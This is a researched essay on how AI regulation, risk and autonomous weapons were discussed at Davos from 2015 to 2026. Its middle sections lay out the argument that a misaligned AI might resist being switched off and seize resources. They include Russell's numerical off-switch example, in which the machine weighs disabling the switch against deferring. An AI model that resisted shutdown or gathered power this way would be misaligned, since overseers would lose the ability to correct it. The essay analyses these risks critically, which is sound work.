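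The Forum hoped to find common ground between the United States, China and other countries, according to ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Launches Councils on AI, IoT, More*. It had no power to make rules for any of them, and companies that might have to obey future rules helped lead the discussion. Its work on government purchasing was more practical, because a government that buys AI can set conditions on data, testing and transparency without passing a new law. Britain published purchasing guidelines of this kind in June 2020 after working on them with the Forum.

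Google had less success with its own council, an outside panel on AI ethics that it announced on 26 March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after employees objected to one of the members. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) conceded that the panel could not work as Google had wanted.

### The companies ask for regulation

Pichai argued for regulation three times in the week of the 2020 meeting: in a Financial Times article dated 19 January, in a speech at the Brussels think tank Bruegel the next day, and in his conversation with Schwab on 22 January. Pichai (2020) wrote in *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI* that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation, and that companies could not simply build new technology and let the market decide how people would use it.

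Pichai wanted different rules for different uses. He said existing rules for medical devices could cover an AI heart monitor, while self-driving cars would need new ones. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, could serve as a foundation. Regulators should consider safety, fairness, accountability and whether a system's decisions could be explained, but they should also be "proportionate" and weigh possible harms against benefits. Above all, Europe and the United States should align their rules. He did not propose a ban, a regulator or a penalty, although he said Google would not support mass surveillance.

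IBM was more detailed. It wanted companies to appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, assess how much harm a system might do, and keep records so that they could explain important decisions. It also wanted industry and government to jointly develop standards for detecting discrimination, for example in housing. Rometty called this approach "precision regulation" and discussed it in Davos with a White House aide and the heads of Siemens and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. IBM (2020) also published a survey it had paid for, in which 62% of Americans and seven in ten Europeans preferred precision regulation, while fewer than 10% wanted broad regulation. The word "precision" may have made that option more attractive to respondents.

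Other leaders agreed that AI needed rules. Nadella wanted the United States, China and the European Union to share a set of principles, and Smith said the world should not wait. The Trump administration was more reluctant. Earlier that month it had published guidelines meant to keep federal agencies from overregulating AI.

The timing gave critics reason to be suspicious. The European Commission was about to publish proposals for AI in "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport. Pichai was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of them, who had already fined Google more than €8 billion in competition cases (Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had reached a market value of $1 trillion days earlier. PBS's *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), an Associated Press story, suggested that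 Google might be hoping to head off a broad crackdown.

IBM was fairly open about wanting to avoid stricter regulation. Chris Padilla, its vice-president for government affairs, told Brody and Carville for *The next frontier in tech policy* (2020) that if companies refused all rules or simply waited, governments would probably react to a future incident with stricter ones. The company's sales had fallen for five quarters in a row, and leading the debate on AI was also a way to win back attention.

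A more serious complaint was that talking about AI let the companies avoid talking about themselves. The South China Morning Post's *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI* reported that executives hardly discussed privacy, competition and misinformation, problems they had apologised for two years earlier. Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had all increased their spending on lobbying in Washington the year before. Google was also facing a federal inquiry into its use of American patients' health data. Pichai told his Davos audience that the data belonged to the hospitals, which leaves open whether patients had agreed to its use.

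None of this makes Pichai's argument for regulation wrong. That same weekend, The New York Times reported that a small start-up was matching photographs of strangers to pictures from the internet, and that about 600 law enforcement agencies were using the service. Google could have built such a tool but had decided not to on ethical grounds. Its restraint did not protect the public, because another company built one. A law would have bound both companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (2020) pointed out that it would also have spared Google a less scrupulous competitor. The company's interest and the public's were therefore similar on this issue.

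The staff protests support the same conclusion. After the dispute over Project Maven, Google adopted principles that excluded work on weapons but still allowed other sales to the military. Engineers had also delayed a security feature that would have helped the company win military contracts. As long as managers set the limits, employees could fight every contract, and managers could later change the limits. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Stefan Heumann of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had argued in 2020 that companies should not have to choose between ethics and profit, and that political institutions should set the rules.

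The European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows Pichai's idea of stricter rules for riskier uses, but it also bans some practices outright, including building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. The United States had no comparable federal law, so the transatlantic alignment he had called critical did not happen.

### From the pandemic to ChatGPT

The pandemic pushed AI down the agenda in January 2021. In an online session about the year ahead, Pichai said technology was keeping much of the economy running. He still thought AI was at a very early stage and would need another 10 to 15 years to solve the problems of the future, according to Business Today (2021). ChatGPT came out 22 months later, and although it did not solve those problems, the public began using AI much sooner than his timetable suggested.

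Early that year the Forum also launched a Global AI Action Alliance of more than 100 organisations to speed up the adoption of "trusted, transparent and inclusive" AI. Krishna sat on its steering committee with Sharan Burrow, the head of the International Trade Union Confederation (ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Introduces Global AI Action Alliance*). The alliance gave organised labour a formal voice, but a union that wanted to slow the adoption of AI would have been at odds with the alliance's stated purpose.

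The war in Ukraine was the main concern at the in-person meeting in May 2022, followed by rising food and energy prices. President Volodymyr Zelensky opened the week by video with an appeal for the heaviest possible sanctions on Russia.

Executives talked about ChatGPT throughout the January 2023 meeting, Reuters reported in the Deccan Herald. Matthew Prince, head of the internet security company Cloudflare, thought generative AI was good enough to be a junior programmer or a "really good thought partner". Cloudflare was already using it to write code. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and companies, called the technology "obviously useful for war" and said the country that advanced fastest would "define the law of the land". Jean-Noël Barrot, a French politician, was due to discuss its effects with a Sony executive. The technology also inspired jokes, including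 ChatBCG, a slide-making bot named after a consulting firm.

Nadella was the most enthusiastic. In the World Economic Forum's *Satya Nadella Says AI Golden Age Is Here* (2023), he told Schwab that a golden age of AI had begun, and described the new tools as a "co-pilot" that would help people do more with less. He cited an expert programmer in Silicon Valley who had become 80% more productive, and an Indian farmer who spoke only a local dialect and had used a GPT model to get through to an obscure government programme. The farmer's case answered part of Nadella's 2016 question well, because the technology had reached a poor rural area within months. But access is only part of the dividend, and one farmer's success is little evidence of who would earn the profits.

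Microsoft had a large stake in AI. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, was considering investing much more, and announced that week that it would offer ChatGPT to its cloud customers. Sudhaman (2023) reported that Nadella, in an interview with the editor of The Wall Street Journal, did acknowledge significant risks.

Despite the excitement, AI was still a secondary subject at the 2023 meeting. The Forum asked leaders to deal first with the economic, energy and food crises. Its Global Risks Report, a yearly survey of worldwide dangers published the week before, ranked the cost of living as the top risk for the next two years and failure to limit climate change as the top risk for the next ten years, with AI in neither top ten. A year later, AP News' *AI is the buzz, the big opportunity and the risk to watch* (2024) called AI "easily the biggest buzzword" in Davos, and OpenAI's chief executive,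 Sam Altman, was drawing crowds on his first visit.

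## Warnings about loss of control, autonomous weapons and surveillance

Rometty told the 2017 meeting that people could always pull the plug on AI, but participants had been hearing otherwise for two years. The press release for the January 2015 meeting did not mention AI, but Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015) listed several sessions on AI and robots in the programme, including one where the Archbishop of Dublin helped lead a discussion of whether technology would take over.

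Four professors from the University of California, Berkeley led another session, on whether machines would make better decisions than humans. Its topics included self-driving cars, the prefrontal cortex and "the realities of artificial superintelligence". Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, almost certainly covered superintelligence. The programme did not match topics to speakers, but the other three were a roboticist, a psychologist and a neuroscientist. The Forum did not televise the session.

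The World Economic Forum televised a panel on 22 January 2015, *A Brave New World?*, made with the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Russell entertained the audience with a robot that could do the laundry but could not find the missing sock, according to an AFP report in the Gulf Times. The conversation then turned to weapons, and Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, warned about "killer robots", which select and attack targets without a human decision. He asked the audience to imagine a child stumbling towards the front line, who might be lost or might be a suicide bomber, and said a human had to decide which. Russell thought such weapons would cut a soldier's life expectancy on the battlefield to "about 10 seconds".

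Roth's example is weaker than it looks, because frightened soldiers also shoot children by mistake, and a machine that made this mistake less often would save lives. His argument about responsibility is stronger, because a court can try a soldier but not a machine. Russell's ten-second figure was a guess about a future war. Drones have since made the front line in Ukraine extremely dangerous, but people have steered most of them.

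Roth was also worried about privacy. He said the government could get all the data in his smartphone because he had shared it. This was too sweeping, as American police generally needed a warrant to search a phone, but they could often get data more easily from the companies that held it. He argued that a robot in the home would extend the problem to the one place where people still had some privacy.

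### How the Forum explained the danger

Less than two weeks earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2015* (2015) had made the case for worrying about superintelligence in a one-page box. The box opened with a recent survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists expected human-level AI in the second half of this century, if not sooner, and much smarter AI a few years or decades after that.

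Müller and Bostrom (2016), two philosophers at Oxford, ran the survey and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The term meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The sample was poor. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited researchers, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out. The Forum quoted only the most-cited group, which avoided the enthusiasts but left it relying on 29 people who had chosen to reply.

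Following Russell, the Forum saw the problem as one of alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people want. It did not expect AI to become conscious and malicious, as in films. If engineers told a very capable system to identify as many potential terrorists as possible, watching everybody all the time would serve that goal well. The engineers never wanted this, but they failed to rule it out. People leave most of what they care about unsaid when they give an instruction. A human assistant fills in the rest from common sense, but a machine that pursues only the stated goal has no reason to.

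Such a mistake would matter little if the engineers could switch the system off and try again, but the argument concluded that they might not be able to. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and energy, and a system cannot pursue its goal once switched off. A system that planned well enough would therefore protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal. The Forum doubted that people could stop a smarter machine from doing this, "any more than chimpanzees can stop humans from doing what they want".

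The comparison with chimpanzees is useful because chimpanzees are stronger than people and still depend on them for survival. But chimpanzees did not design humans, while engineers design the machine and can test it, restrict its access to networks and watch what it does. The argument therefore depends on whether engineers would notice a bad goal while they could still control the machine. It supports little more than the Forum's claim that it was "not clear" that people could stop such a system.

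Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied this problem, had made much the same case a month earlier in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He included two figures that the Forum's box left out. On average, the most-cited scientists had put an 8% probability on human-level AI leading to an "existential catastrophe" and 40% on an "on balance good" outcome, the highest they gave any outcome. He stressed that the case did not assume such AI was coming soon. He expected it later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making it safe would take several decades of work. He conceded that the technical problem might be easier than it looked, or that governments might cooperate as they had to protect the ozone layer.

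The box brought the concerns of a small group of researchers to a large audience, but it does not show that Davos as a whole was worried. The Forum's staff had interviewed Russell in November 2014, and he and Muehlhauser sat on its advisory council on AI and robotics. CSER, the Cambridge centre, noted with approval that the Forum had reinforced the message of two of its own advisers, Russell and Bostrom.

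### Russell's asteroid

Russell returned in January 2016 for another televised panel, the World Economic Forum's *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He appeared with Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; Ya-Qin Zhang, president of the Chinese search company Baidu; and Matthew Grob, chief technology officer of the chip maker Qualcomm.

Moore expected AI to take over more and more work that seemed to need human ingenuity, but also to make the world safer. Zhang worried that people would become too dependent on it. He thought they already remembered less because they could search for everything, and might soon forget how to drive. According to Insurance Journal, he thought this was acceptable if people used the freed attention for something better, but wondered whether they could still function if the systems failed.

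Russell wanted research on control to start at once. He argued that people would begin work immediately if they learned that a huge asteroid would hit the planet in 75 years, according to Science|Business' *Hope and fear over artificial intelligence* (2016). He also compared DeepMind's Atari program to a newborn baby that could play most of the games at a superhuman level after one afternoon. This was an exaggeration, since the program had fallen well short of a professional on many games.

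The asteroid comparison assumes that the danger is certain, which the sceptics disputed. Astronomers can calculate an orbit, so they would know that the asteroid was coming, when it would arrive and roughly what it would do. Nobody knew any of this about superintelligence. Even without that certainty, some research was worth paying for if the AI scientists' 8% was even roughly right. In early 2025, when astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of about 3% of hitting the Earth in 2032, space agencies arranged extra observations, although it was large enough to destroy only a city, not a civilisation.

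A more practical objection is that early work may be wasted when nobody knows what the technology will look like. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The objection has held up poorly, because some early research on conveying human wishes to a machine became useful within five years. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred, and OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions.

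Russell also argued that nobody could predict when general intelligence would arrive. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would not help predict it, because faster computers were not enough. A few breakthroughs might be enough, but breakthroughs are by nature unpredictable. This argument is consistent with his asteroid comparison only if the 75 years was an illustration and not a forecast.

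Researchers' own forecasts mostly support his view. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and that a new group in 2019 gave 2060. The two groups' dates were close, but people who answered both times moved theirs from 2062 to 2076. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, and the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, a one-year change large enough to make such forecasts a weak guide.

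Russell was less right about computing power. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the errors of language models fall predictably as developers add computing power and data, and companies have since planned their spending around such trends. But the trends hold for a design that Google researchers invented in 2017, which no one could have predicted from transistor counts. Developers can also use the trends to predict a model's error rate much better than what it will be able to do. This uncertainty was a good reason for Russell to start early, but it did not justify saying that the danger was either close or centuries away.

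### Replies from the roboticists

Ken Goldberg, the roboticist in the Berkeley group, thought the subject was a distraction. In Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let's talk Multiplicity* (2015), he said the 2015 meeting was full of talk about the singularity, a supposed point at which computers surpass humans, and that most roboticists thought the idea was nonsense. He saw no sign that computers were getting better at creativity or design, and said robots still struggled with tasks people find easy, such as clearing the dinner table.

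Goldberg proposed "multiplicity" instead, in which groups of people work with groups of machines. Google's search engine is an example, since its software ranks web pages using the judgments of the millions of people who link to them. Part of the appeal is that when several people or programs make different mistakes, the errors tend to cancel out, so a varied group can beat its best member. According to Goldberg, Rodney Brooks, whose company made factory robots, and Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon agreed in principle, as did even Peter Diamandis, a well-known promoter of the singularity.

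Brooks was blunter in a November 2014 essay, calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people saw a real advance in one narrow skill and wrongly assumed that a machine with its own intentions must be near. At Davos he talked about robots that could help old people into the bath, which he said would be needed because there would soon be too few carers.

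Goldberg and Brooks were right about the machines of 2015, and Goldberg's picture of people working alongside AI describes many offices today. But his evidence about creativity no longer holds, now that AI designs images, writes software and proves theorems. Neither man really answered Russell. Brooks argued that machines would not become malevolent, but Russell had not predicted that they would. Goldberg's multiplicity is a good way to use machines that are worse than people at some things and better at others, but it offers no protection once a machine is better at nearly everything and has the wrong goal.

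Grob replied more simply on the 2016 panel that the opportunities outweighed the threats. He mentioned security as a concern but added that AI could help there too, for instance by spotting unusual behaviour on a phone. He may well have been right about the balance, since the scientists in Müller and Bostrom's survey also thought a good outcome much more likely than a catastrophe. But the bad outcome is still worth trying to prevent, especially if it would be permanent, just as airlines spend heavily on preventing crashes even though they do far more good than harm.

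### The 2017 risk report

The World Economic Forum asked its network of experts about 12 emerging technologies for *The Global Risks Report 2017* (2017). It counted almost 750 respondents in the report, although it had given the number as nearly 900 in a press release two months earlier. The respondents were mostly optimistic. Averaged over all 12 technologies, they put the chance of benefits between 55% and 75% and the chance of harm between 25% and 45%.

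AI and robotics, which the Forum treated as one technology, scored above average on both counts, as did biotechnology and new kinds of computing. Respondents also named AI and robotics most often as a technology that would worsen economic, geopolitical and technological risks. When they chose the three technologies most in need of better governance, AI and robotics came first and biotechnology second. More than 40% picked each, compared with the 25% expected if people had chosen at random. The World Economic Forum (2016) called the two "clear outliers". The demand for governance was easier to understand for AI, which had very few rules, than for biotechnology, which already had plenty. But respondents were not asked which harms they had in mind, so the results do not distinguish worries about factory jobs from worries about superintelligence.

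Two Forum staff members, Nicholas Davis and Thomas Philbeck, wrote the chapter on AI. They called superintelligence "for now, only a theoretical threat" and noted that predictions for human-level AI ranged from the 2030s to never. Even so, they thought it prudent, and perhaps a moral duty, to consider how to avoid the worst outcomes. Most of the chapter concerned narrower systems already in use, such as trading programs that had contributed to sudden stock market crashes.

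Russell contributed a page on how to build a machine that people could switch off. He called the difficulty the "King Midas" problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. His solution was to leave the machine uncertain about what people want and let it learn from their behaviour. A simple example with invented numbers shows why that might work. A machine is considering a plan that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is:

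0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner stops only the bad plan, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The machine does better by letting its owner decide. If it were certain the plan was good, both options would be worth 10, so it would gain nothing from the switch. The result also depends on the owner recognising a bad plan. Russell, who called his idea a "glimmer of hope", admitted that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

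Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy wrote about weapons in the same chapter. His main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. Rickli argued that a weapon built the same way would not distinguish between a victory that killed one adversary and one that killed 1,000, and so would break the rule of war that force must be proportionate. This is a military version of Russell's problem of misstated goals. Engineers could add a penalty for deaths, but they would have to choose its size, and commanders and lawyers have never managed to express that as a number. Rickli also feared that swarms of cheap weapons would overwhelm defences and reward whoever attacked first. He thought it might already be too late for a ban.

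### Harari on data and power

On 24 January 2018, the day Pichai ranked AI above fire and electricity, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a much darker talk, *Will the Future Be Human?* (World Economic Forum, 2018), in the main hall. Danaylov noted in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum* (2018) that Harari spoke between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. Few earlier warnings about AI at Davos had such a prominent place.

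Harari feared the people who would own the data. He warned that algorithms that understood people better than they understood themselves could predict their desires and manipulate their emotions, which might lead to "digital dictatorships". TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) summarised his theory that democracies performed better than dictatorships in the 20th century because they spread information and decisions among many institutions. Dictatorships concentrated both in one place, and no central office could process so much information. AI might reverse this, because machine learning works best with large amounts of data in one place.

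When he returned in 2020, Harari argued that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to "hack humans" (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). He imagined a North Korea where everyone wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure and brain activity, so the police know who is angry while clapping for the leader. He told the executives that they would not be safe either, since Stalin had watched senior communists most closely. He also warned that poorer countries might become "data colonies", governed from San Francisco or Beijing by someone who knew the secrets of every politician and judge.

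Harari's formula is a slogan, and the bracelet is the least convincing part of his warning. A racing heart can result from anger, fear or climbing stairs. Central planners also failed for reasons other than a lack of computing power. For example, subordinates lied to them, and more data does not solve that problem. But a dictator can find the people who organise a protest without reading minds, using phone records, private messages and face recognition, and governments could already use all of these in 2020. On that point, Harari's warning was a broader version of the one Roth had given while holding a phone.

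Harari set aside robots that rebel against humans and said that "far more primitive AI" could upset the world. He also described how people could lose control without any machine resisting them. Banks, employers and governments hand over one decision after another to software because it performs better, until nobody can explain why a customer was refused a loan. This is likelier than the danger Russell described because it requires only that people find the software convenient, not that the machine be very capable. People could in principle reverse it, for instance by requiring banks to give reasons.

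### AI risk and autonomous weapons in 2026

AI has climbed the Forum's risk rankings since January 2023, when it was in the top ten of neither the two-year nor the ten-year list. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th in severity over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. The Forum suggested that respondents saw the harm as still distant, or as part of other risks such as war and misinformation. AI also came eighth when respondents chose the top risk for 2026 itself, though only 4% picked it. The ranking doesn't measure how many people now share Russell's concern, because the category covers jobs and security as well as loss of control.

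Negotiations on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Countries began discussing the weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Reuters reported in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision.

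The Swiss chair called the deal a concrete result in a divided world. Campaigners called it watered down, and Brazil's ambassador, whose country had pressed for full negotiations, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Activists say drones able to choose their own targets have already struck in a few conflicts, although armies have not yet deployed them widely. Harari had said in 2020 that the obstacle was that every country says it does not want killer robots but cannot trust its rivals to do without them.

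In 2015 the World Economic Forum pointed out that agreement took 60 years for biological weapons and 80 for chemical ones, so 14 years of talks would not be unusual. It also thought that near-unanimous public support for a ban would be fairly easy to win, as with landmines. The landmine ban may also prove relevant to how a ban is negotiated. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no country has a veto. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.
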